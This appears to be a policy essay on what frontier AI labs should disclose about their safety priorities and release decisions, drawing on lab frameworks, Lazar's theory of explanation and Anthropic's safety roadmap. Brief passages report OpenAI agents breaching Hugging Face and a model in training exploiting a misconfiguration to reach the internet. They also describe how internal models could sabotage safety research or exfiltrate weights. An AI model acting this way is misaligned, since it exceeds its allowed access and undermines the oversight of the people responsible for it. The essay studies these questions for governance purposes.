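# What AI labs should disclose about their safety priorities and release decisions

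## Which decisions are at issue, and what could be made public about them?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as AI labs, train general-purpose AI models that answer questions, write computer code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Every lab has to make two kinds of decision about safety. The first is safety prioritisation, which means choosing which safety problems to work on and how much staff, money and computing power to give each one. The second is the release decision, made when a model is finished or nearly finished, about whether to offer it to people outside the company, delay it, restrict it to some customers or shelve it.

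Both decisions affect people who have no say in them. How much those people can learn about the decisions depends partly on what labs must publish by law and partly on what they disclose voluntarily.

### Choosing the problems

OpenAI's record illustrates fairly well how prioritisation looks from outside. In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced a new team and listed the catastrophic risks the team would track: individualised persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. In April 2025, a new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* changed the list. To be on the main list, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to existing dangers, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement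 met these criteria. Nuclear and radiological threats moved to a second list of risks for further study. OpenAI removed persuasion altogether, saying that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of its problems needed solutions at the level of society.

A year later, OpenAI partly restored manipulation to its stated risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, names "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, though OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. OpenAI now keeps two lists, and a risk can be on one but not the other. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), an essay by Andrew Maynard in The Future of Being Human, treats such differences as a clue to how AI companies choose which risks to prioritise.

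Lists are easy to see, but most prioritisation happens in smaller choices, such as whom a manager hires, which experiment gets the chips this week, and whether a worrying result gets a follow-up. Many people make these choices continuously, and hardly anyone records them as a single decision. Occasionally a figure becomes public. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is capacity the company could have used for something else.

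The lack of a record matters when somebody disputes a lab's priorities. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleging a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." To test that allegation, a court or anyone else would want to know how OpenAI divided its staff and computing power over time, which a list of tracked risks doesn't show.

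### Deciding on a release

A release decision is much easier to identify, because it has a date, an owner and a product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as releasing an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. Besides deciding whether to release a system, a lab can choose to widen access gradually, admit only approved users, or keep the model on its own servers and let customers use it remotely.

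OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out one procedure in detail. Staff first run automated tests with warning levels set in advance and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, uses the report to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The threshold is "High" if the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways harm could come about, the protections against each and the risk that remains. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the details may change, but a procedure like this produces written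 records at every step.

On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In November OpenAI released a specialised model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that only a small group of vetted customers got it at first. Anthropic had been more restrictive in April, when it gave its Mythos Preview model to a few cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general commercial release.

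### Training and internal use

After a lab chooses which problems to work on, and before it releases a product, it trains a model and then usually uses it in-house. Outsiders cannot use the model during this period. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage.

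Labs may use a model in-house for months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and that Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. The paper also explains why a model can do damage in that time. An internal model often has access to the company's code, its security controls, and the systems that train and test other models. It is typically more capable than anything the lab sells, and some staff may use versions without the safety filters that customers get. A malicious employee, or a model acting on its own in ways nobody intended, could exploit this to sabotage safety research, help mount an attack, or copy the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make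 up the model) to somewhere outside the lab's control.

Some of this has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a model still in training used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). After training, OpenAI's employees can give an in-house model wider internet access and access to the company's message channels, code and infrastructure, and the risk rises with that access.

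Internal use can also lead to harm more slowly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use is "upstream" of release: labs use their best models to speed up research, so choices that no outsider can examine shape which products appear and how soon. This seems right, and it connects prioritisation decisions to release decisions. A lab makes a prioritisation decision when it assigns a model to research on cheaper training and not to research on safeguards. Its decision to first let staff use the model looks a lot like a release decision with a smaller audience.

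Writers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines it as deployment within the company that develops the system, and found at the time that governance of it "appears absent". California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that touch on it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can buy the same model. The second definition covers more of what could go wrong, but the timing of disclosure matters most for models that nobody outside the lab can use. If a lab explains its decisions only on launch day, the period of in-house risk has already passed, and the lab may never explain its decisions about a model it doesn't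 launch.

### Outcome, reasons, evidence, deliberation

When people ask a lab to be "transparent" about a decision, they may be asking for any of four things.

The **outcome** is what the lab decided, such as leaving persuasion off its list of safety priorities or releasing a model only to vetted customers. The **reasons** are the considerations the lab offers in support of the decision. The **evidence** is what the reasons are based on, such as test results, incident data or trials of safeguards. The **deliberation** is the process that led to the decision, including drafts, advice, rejected options and objections.

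*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, makes a similar distinction. It says disclosure should give insight into the motives for a decision, the evidence that justifies it, and its costs and benefits. It does not list deliberation, which deserves a separate place because it can differ from the stated reasons. A lab may publish a sound argument for releasing a model even though its committee was split or a competitor's launch date actually settled the matter. Published reasons let a reader judge whether the decision is defensible, but only the deliberation shows whether the lab made it for those reasons.

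A lab can also disclose the evidence for a decision separately from its reasons. It can publish forty pages of test scores without saying what score would have stopped the launch, or state a clear reason without giving any evidence for it.

OpenAI's framework treats the four differently. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasoning for the decision, with redactions where necessary. It keeps an internal record of the reports that went to the Safety Advisory Group and of the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

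### Who gets the information, and when

Disclosure has four audiences: employees, government, assessors and the public. Employees need information to object, or to report that the lab is breaking its own policy. Government needs it to decide whether to make rules, enforce them or step in. Assessors, who are outside experts who check a lab's claims, need far more raw material than employees or government. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they can receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on the evaluation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publishing the results and settling disputes. The public is the widest audience and includes customers, journalists,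 academics and people who never use the product.

A lab can disclose the same fact in different detail to different audiences. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a lab publish a general account of what its internal models do, and tell regulators or trusted outsiders exactly which parts of the training process those models run and with how much autonomy. Delaney and colleagues would put the lab's defences against malicious insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, since a public version could show people how to get around them.

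Labs also choose when to disclose. Disclosing before a decision lets others influence it, while disclosing when the decision is made lets people act on it, for instance by choosing whether to use a new model. A lab can also report afterwards what happened, so that others can check its predictions. Reporting of this kind is still uneven. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil-society groups, rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations in 2025–2026 as moderate among the leading companies and limited in the rest of the field.

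| Decision | Outcome | Reasons | Evidence | Deliberation | Audiences and their use for it | Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prioritisation | Risks on the list; staff, money and computing power for each | How the lab ranks risks; why one was dropped | Threat studies, incident data, spending records | Budget proposals, objections, rejected options | Public and government: spot neglected risks. Assessors: plan tests. Staff: object | Before a list or budget changes; at the change; at regular intervals after |
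| Release decision | Release, delay, restriction or shelving | Why the remaining risk is or isn't acceptable | Capability tests, trials of safeguards | Committee advice, dissent, drafts | Public: decide on use. Government: decide whether to step in. Assessors: check claims. Staff: raise concerns | Before launch; at launch; after, as incidents and usage data come in |

### The documents

Labs put most of this information into four kinds of document. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests during training and before and after deployment. A system card is published with a particular model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. Cards vary considerably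 in how well they explain the release decision.

A risk report periodically assesses the lab's models and safeguards as a whole. Delaney and colleagues propose that a lab also write one whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity is safe enough to proceed. The idea comes from industries like aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It describes full safety cases as a goal, an "aspirational north star", more than a current practice.

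Three of the four deal mainly with whether particular models and activities are safe enough. Only the framework gives much information about priorities, through its list of risks, and the list doesn't show how many people work on each risk.

### Starting from the reader

With so many possible combinations, a lab needs some way to choose. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft of July 2026, borrows one from financial reporting. "Information is material if it helps someone make a decision", and a company should publish what is material and leave out the rest, because unnecessary detail can hide what matters. In the stricter wording of reporting standards, information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts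 With the Audience*, defend the approach: find out who will read the report and what they have to decide, and work back to the contents. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it, as the article discloses.)

The draft covers all kinds of companies that develop or use AI and creates no new duties, but it is unusually direct about priorities. It suggests, among other things, that companies consider disclosing how they prioritize risks and impacts, and the people, budget and time they allocate to managing them. For harms to people, it proposes that the ranking consider how many people are affected, how severely, and whether the harm can be remedied.

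A Partnership on AI table lists regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers as primary readers of system cards, and ranks civil-society groups one level lower. It lists civil society as the only primary audience for voluntary reports on a company's AI governance and strategy. If the table is accurate, a lab that explains a release only in its system card has written mostly for specialists.

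The approach's weakness is that it works best for readers who already know what they have to decide, such as investors. A citizen who has never heard that a lab dropped persuasion from its list has no decision that the news could affect, but may be the person who would have objected. The company also applies the test itself. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, argue that policy should often favour disclosure to everyone, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to notice a technology's harms. The two positions are partly compatible if "user" includes people who might find a problem nobody has asked about.

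The decision a reader has to make also helps determine when a lab should disclose information. A regulator who may want to stop a launch needs the evidence before launch day, while a customer can wait for the system card. Decisions about safety priorities aren't tied to a launch, so no event prompts a lab to explain them. Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend a regular, predictable schedule for corporate reports in general, and it is hard to see what else would work for prioritisation.

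## Why would a private company owe the public its reasons?

Companies routinely choose research projects and launch dates without explaining their choices to the public. They answer to their owners, keep their contracts and obey the law. A carmaker doesn't publish the minutes of the meeting where it decided to move engineers from brakes to batteries. Anyone who thinks AI labs owe the public their reasons has to say what makes labs different, or accept that many other companies owe reasons too.

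In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues in detail for such a duty. He writes about computer systems that exercise power over people, from welfare algorithms to social media feeds, and his examples include AI labs. He notes that OpenAI would not say what data it had used to train GPT-4.

### From power to explanation

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. One of his cases is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and informs American decisions about whom to detain before trial. People used to be able to influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the chief executive of Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, can do it by telling engineers to use one notion of fairness instead of another.

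Power like this isn't necessarily bad, but Lazar thinks it always conflicts, at least on its face, with things democracies value. It exposes people to the risk of wrongful interference, puts some people above others, and leaves a community less in control of its own affairs. Good results can outweigh these objections but don't remove them. Answering them properly requires the power to be legitimate, meaning that rules limit it, the powerful apply those rules consistently, and people can challenge decisions and eventually replace whoever makes them. It also requires authority, which is the right to exercise the power at all. Where the power governs people, he thinks that right comes from democratic authorisation.

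Legitimacy and authority both depend on publicity, which means that the people who authorise a power must be able to find out whether its holders have the right to use it and are using it properly. Lazar imagines a state that does everything for good ends, but whose citizens can never find out whether it follows the rules or has any right to rule. He thinks it almost true by definition that this state would lack both legitimacy and authority. Citizens can't hold officials to a rule if they can never detect a breach of it. They also can't be the officials' equals, because part of equality is being able to see that others treat you as an equal.

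For authority, he imagines a town that picks a hundred residents at random as special litter constables, tells only them, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop, and you can't check whether this person is a constable. He concludes from this example that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

To judge whether power is legitimate, people need to know who made a decision and how, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions. The explanation must let a reasonably competent citizen make that judgement, but it need not cover every technical detail. Nor must the powerful explain every decision as they make it, so long as they could if asked. Explaining the system for making decisions is often enough, and where openness would defeat the purpose, Lazar would let the community's representatives receive the explanation instead.

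But the litter constables example supports less than the rest of the argument needs. A badge, or a list on the town hall door, would show who may order people about without giving any reason for choosing these particular hundred residents. Authority alone may therefore require little disclosure, but legitimacy requires much more, because nobody can check whether officials treated like cases alike without seeing how they decided. This difference matters a lot for private companies.

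### Why a sound justification isn't enough

A lab may owe the public more than a good argument for a release. Lazar would call such an argument a "mere justification", which shows that an act was permissible. An explanation tells people how and why the act came about. Suppose a lab's leadership releases a model because a rival is about to launch, and somebody then writes a sound case for the model's safety. That case justifies the release without explaining it, so the public can judge what the lab did but can't tell how the lab decided or what gave it the right to decide.

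A lab's explanation matters even if the model really was safe, partly because a decision can be right by accident. Lazar wants the powerful to decide correctly and robustly, so that a small change in the evidence would not have led them to a very different decision. A lab that got lucky with one model will probably use the same process on the next. The public also needs explanations most when a decision was wrong. No honest justification exists in that case, so a duty to justify decisions, rather than explain them, would offer the public least when it most needs an explanation.

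Some critics doubt that such explanations are available, since people rarely know why they decided something and tend to make up reasons afterwards. Lazar replies that an institution can explain itself without referring to anyone's private motives. It can report the procedure it followed, the evidence it used, the rationale people gave at the time, and whether the decision-maker had the authority to decide. A lab could easily state which tests it ran, who signed off, and whether it treated the last model with similar scores the same way.

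A better objection is that results matter more than explanations. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a well-understood drug that works less well. Lazar accepts this about medicine but thinks it depends on special conditions: trials can measure whether the drug works, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. Labs only partly meet these conditions. A lab can measure how often its model gives bad advice and correct the problem, but it can't run a trial on a rare catastrophe. It also earns money by releasing models, so its interests can conflict with the public's exactly when the evidence is unclear.

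Lazar holds that the powerful owe explanations to the individuals their decisions constrain, but mainly to the political community as a whole. He imagines a decision that was right in substance but that nobody had the authority to make. The person it affects may have no valid complaint, since they got what they should have, but everyone else does, because the community has a right to settle who exercises power and how. In *The right to explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh defends a right that belongs to individuals, which Lazar considers compatible with his own view. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes Lazar's central point to be that explanation serves the community's oversight more than any one person's understanding of their own case.

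The community version suits AI labs better. A bank that refuses a loan has an applicant to answer to. When a lab launches a model or drops a risk from its list, there is usually no applicant, and an individual right would have little to attach to. (Whether people feel that a decision is legitimate is another matter, which researchers study by experiment.)

### Kant, Rawls and Sidgwick

Under the test of publicity that Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, roughly the policy behind it, is incompatible with being made public. In one of his cases, a state has promised to help another and wonders whether it may break the promise if its own survival is at stake. If it announced this policy, other states would avoid allying with it, so Kant concludes that the policy is illegitimate. A lab that published safety commitments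 while privately planning to drop them whenever a rival pulled ahead would fail the test in much the same way.

Kant's test applies to policies, so individual acts can still be secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on the mafia. Announcing a policy that included the raid's date would defeat it, yet the raid isn't unjust, and the police can make public a general policy of unannounced raids. The result therefore depends on how generally the policy is described, and Kant gives no rule for that. On a sensible reading, a lab could keep the details of a security flaw secret if it published a rule for when it does so.

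Passing Kant's test also doesn't make a policy just. Kant points out that someone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide their plans. A lab far enough ahead of its rivals and regulators could announce an unfair policy and lose nothing by it, so the test is a weak protection against the companies people have most reason to worry about.

The American political philosopher John Rawls went further and asked for rules that people actually know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his condition is that everyone should know the principles of justice and know that others know them, the principles should be clear enough to follow, and people should be able to verify whether others comply. (This is separate from his better-known idea of public reason, which restricts the kinds of reasons that may justify political power.) Rawls meant the condition for a society's basic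 institutions, so it doesn't apply directly to a company.

The dispute over verification applies fairly well to labs. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice sometimes requires only a good-faith effort. His example was wartime Britain, where everyone had to "do his bit" but nobody could have said exactly how much that was. A lab might well describe its safety work as the same kind of effort. Defenders of Rawls can answer that verification matters more as the sacrifices grow, because people who give up a lot want assurance that others are doing so too. A lab that delays a profitable model has reason to want that assurance about its competitors, whatever the public wants.

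The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick made a candid case for secrecy in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Some lies do more good than harm, for example, but if everyone accepted this, the general feeling against lying would fade. He also concluded that people who hold this view should keep it fairly secret. The equivalent today would be a lab executive who hides a danger because disclosing it would do more harm than good, and who also hides that the lab makes such choices.

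Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He objected to the kind of society it requires, in which a small class knows the real grounds of the rules and uses the rules to manage everyone else. The legal philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the more practical objection that even if the public is foolish, secrecy helps only if the leaders are less foolish, and that depends on how they became leaders. Boards and investors choose the heads of AI labs, partly for their ability to run a business. This may be a good way to choose executives, but it gives no particular reason to trust their judgement about what the public can handle.

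### In our name, on our behalf, by our leave

A critic can accept the whole argument about states and still deny that a private company, such as the carmaker, needs anyone's authorisation. In an earlier draft of the paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar addressed this objection by distinguishing three ways a community can authorise power.

Public bodies act in our name, using common resources to do things for us and for reasons that apply to us. Private companies normally act by our leave, meaning the community permits them to exercise power but they don't represent it. Lazar describes this as the typical market power of a company in a capitalist economy. Between these two cases, a private company may act on our behalf, doing work that the community could have given to a public authority. Lazar's main example is online copyright, where governments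 have left much of the enforcement to platforms. He also includes companies that govern part of digital life because no state has stepped in, even if nobody formally asked them to.

What a company owes depends on whether it acts on our behalf or merely by our leave. When it acts on our behalf, the standards of legitimacy and authority apply with much the same force as they would to a public agency, and Lazar insists on access to the decision-maker's reasons "at least when they act in our name". When it acts by our leave, he holds that it must be able to show its authorisation, but the standards of legitimacy may not apply. A business that breaks no law can easily show that it has permission.

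The final version drops this three-way distinction and limits the publicity requirement to high-stakes governing power. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. A social media company governs in this sense when it decides which posts to remove, while a company that sells a popular product may have plenty of power without governing anyone.

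Lazar doubts that customers' consent is enough to justify the arrangement. Consent means little when the only alternative is to leave the digital world, and users have no right to accept harms on behalf of other people. The draft adds that competition doesn't fully solve the problem. If people may choose a careless platform because a careful one also exists, the careless platform benefits from the money its competitor spends on being careful.

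When a lab chooses research topics, it mostly acts by our leave, because it spends its own money and its employees' time and sets no rules for anyone outside. On Lazar's argument, the lab owes the public hardly any explanation for these choices, however important the topic. An exception should be made for documents that labs write to meet legal duties, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. To the extent that the law lets a lab choose the risks and thresholds in such a document, the lab is writing part of a public standard, which is much closer to acting on our behalf. The exception covers the choice of those risks and thresholds, but not the hiring and computing decisions that make up most of prioritisation.

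A lab that releases a model may simply be selling a product, but it also sets rules for the people who use it. Lazar treats GPT-4's refusals to answer certain requests as decisions that govern its users on grounds they can't see, and he counts Anthropic's publication of a "constitution" for its Claude models as a step forward. The case for owing the public reasons is stronger when a lab restricts a release. When OpenAI offered its security-flaw model only to vetted customers, and when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few cybersecurity partners, each company decided who could hold a potentially dangerous tool. A public licensing office could make that decision. A lab that makes it instead is acting on our behalf in Lazar's sense, and should be able to state its criteria and show that it applied them evenly.

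Lazar's final argument is about governing people, so it applies to how a lab rations and polices access to its models. It applies much less to whether the lab should have launched them at all, which is the decision that worries most people. If a model makes fraud easier, its release harms people who have never used it, but it doesn't govern them, because it doesn't subject them to any rule.

### Risk to people outside

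A separate argument fills much of this gap, and it doesn't depend on labs governing anyone. Labs expose outsiders to a risk of serious harm that those outsiders haven't agreed to and can't easily avoid. The labs also know far more than outsiders do about how large the risk is and what they have done to reduce it. Anyone who puts others in this position owes them, or someone acting for them, enough information to judge the danger and respond. People already expect roughly this of chemical plants, whose neighbours may ask what is in the tanks.

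Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to be the target of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and OpenAI's customers could not have consented on its behalf by signing a contract with OpenAI. Lazar makes a similar point about users who give away other people's data, though the harm there is mostly to privacy.

Lazar also links explanation to risk more directly. He argues that people who don't know how somebody makes decisions that affect them must assign some substantial probability to those decisions being unreliable, so explanations are strictly necessary for them not to be subjected to risk. As it stands, this argument is incomplete. My ignorance doesn't make a careful lab any likelier to have an accident, and a published explanation won't prevent an accident at a careless one unless somebody acts on it. The argument instead supports disclosure to people who can act, whether by patching their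 software, demanding a delay or passing a law.

The risk argument usefully differs from Lazar's on who is owed reasons and when the duty begins. A lab in California can endanger people in Kenya, who belong to no community that authorised it and have no vote over those who regulate it. The risk argument includes them because the duty is to those at risk rather than to the lab's own political community. The duty also begins when the lab starts running the model, since a model can do damage before any launch, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

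It is less obvious that the argument extends to prioritisation. A university group that studies persuasion and ignores cyberattacks puts nobody in danger, because it didn't create the problem it ignores, and it would be strange to demand its reasons. But a lab also builds the model. If it trains a system that is good at manipulating people and assigns nobody to study manipulation, its neglect is part of how it exposes others to harm. Its priorities help determine how much danger remains when the model goes into use, and which dangers the lab won't notice.

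This gives outsiders a claim to know about a lab's priorities, but only where those priorities affect the risk outsiders bear. They can ask which serious dangers the lab has left unstudied, whether its effort on each is roughly proportionate, and why it dropped one from its priorities. They can't, on these grounds, ask why one researcher was hired or one experiment received computing power in a particular week, unless such choices add up to a real gap. Similarly, if a carmaker moved engineers from brakes to batteries and its cars became slower to stop, drivers and pedestrians would be entitled to know about the brakes, and probably about the decision to neglect them, but they wouldn't need the minutes of the company's meetings.

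## What do labs disclose about the safety problems they choose to work on?

Labs publish a fair amount about which safety problems they consider important but very little about the resources they devote to each. Published material includes research agendas, lists of tracked risks and, at Anthropic, a set of safety goals with dates. As of late 2026, of the five best-known American labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), only Anthropic appears to have published a recent figure for the share of its research computing power that goes to safety work, and that figure covers a single week.

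### Agendas, and reasons for changing them

Google DeepMind has explained some of its choices fairly well. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sorts the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), mistakes, and structural risks from interactions among many people and AI systems. The company focused on misuse and misalignment. It expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with much of the risk from mistakes, and it left structural risks out of scope. Critics can dispute reasons like these more easily than a bare list of risks.

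Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, also explained why they would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. They had put a lot of work into the tool, but *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) reported that a much simpler method was better at spotting harmful intent in users' prompts. The researchers published the decision, the reason and the test results together. But this was a choice between research techniques, and labs rarely explain in such detail why they cut a whole team.

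Outsiders often learn about team changes from people who leave. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for artificial general intelligence, announced that he was leaving and said the company would move his team's members to other groups.

Meta and xAI probably disclose the least. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither framework shows how the company's researchers divide their time, and OpenAI's list doesn't either.

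### The superalignment promise

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI also made an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over the next four years.

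The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Shortly afterwards, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting the promised 20%.

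Kahn's account relies on anonymous sources, though it fits what Leike said under his own name. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any figures that would settle the matter.

The wording would have made the promise hard to check even with figures. "Secured to date" fixed the total at its July 2023 level, so the team's share of OpenAI's computing capacity would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI had 100 units of capacity at the time and 1,000 two years later, giving the team 20 units would keep the promise but amount to only 2% of the company's capacity. The announcement also didn't say whether the team would get its share evenly over four years or mostly at the end, so OpenAI could have provided very little in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule.

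A researcher deciding whether to join OpenAI, or a legislator deciding whether labs needed stricter rules, might reasonably have relied on the 20% figure. Neither could have discovered a shortfall until members of the team started to talk, so the promise gave them very little information about OpenAI's actual priorities. It did let departing staff and journalists compare what happened with a definite number, which would have been harder with a vaguer promise.

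### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic (2026) took a different approach in February 2026, when it released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development in some circumstances, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. It also introduced periodic risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of safety goals with target dates. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic listed these goals:

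| Area | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Explore unconventional defences against the world's best-resourced attackers ("moonshot" projects) | 15 and 30 September 2026 |
| Security | Complete a strong majority of a list of improvements to the company's internal systems | 1 July 2027 |
| Safeguards | Get better at finding ways around Anthropic's own protections than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so | 1 January 2027 |
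| Safeguards | Automate investigations of misuse, starting with possible cyberattacks on some products | 1 January 2027 |
| Alignment | Systematically check training data and Claude's behaviour against its published constitution | 1 October 2026 |
| Several areas | Keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models | 1 January 2027 |
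| Policy | Publish proposals for regulation that becomes stricter as the risks increase | 1 July 2026 |

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls the goals in the company's roadmap "not hard commitments but rather public goals," and Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly. Anthropic can change the goals, though it says it will strive not to make one less ambitious simply because it can't meet it. It must report changes and missed goals in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It removes some sensitive details from the public roadmap, but gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but doesn't judge the results.

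Anthropic says it wants these goals to be public because it hopes they will force the company to do safety work that it would otherwise struggle to prioritise and fund. This work often needs cooperation and sometimes sacrifices from several departments, and it can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

The first updates show how the grading works. On 2 April, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals. It had launched its moonshot security projects, which meant selecting two projects and starting work on them, and it had finished an internal report on how changes to its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals were fairly easy to meet. Finding more weaknesses than hundreds of outsiders is harder, because Anthropic can't do it just by starting a project or writing a report.

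On 5 May Anthropic postponed the first phase of the moonshot projects from 15 May to 30 September so that it could use the resources for the broader list of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. Early discussions had also made the company sceptical that isolated networks, one of the ideas under study, would be feasible within one to two years. This is an unusually clear public account of what a lab delayed, what it chose to do instead and why, although an outsider still can't tell how many people changed projects or check the comparison of safety benefits.

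Data retention went less well from the public's point of view. Anthropic had promised that within six weeks it would either set a follow-up goal or announce that it wouldn't. It kept that promise in May by announcing that it would not set one. It said that it had started a major project on data retention, that other internal processes would keep the work moving, and that it would publish its thinking. That may all be true, but outsiders no longer have a deadline to hold the company to.

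*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the roadmap. GovAI hopes other companies will adopt the idea, but worries that they will instead use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. The superalignment episode gives this view some support, since outsiders would have learned more from a modest goal with regular updates than they did from OpenAI's 20% commitment. But Anthropic sets its own goals and decides whether it has met them. The policy also puts a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of overseeing the allocation of "sufficient resources", but doesn't specify how much is sufficient.

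### Six per cent of what?

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a figure for how much computing power it gives to safety work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. Safety here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well a lab oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

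This percentage is a share of the computing power used for AI research and development, which presumably excludes the large amount Anthropic needs to run Claude for customers. If research and development took half of the company's computing power that week, for example, safety work would have received 3% of the total.

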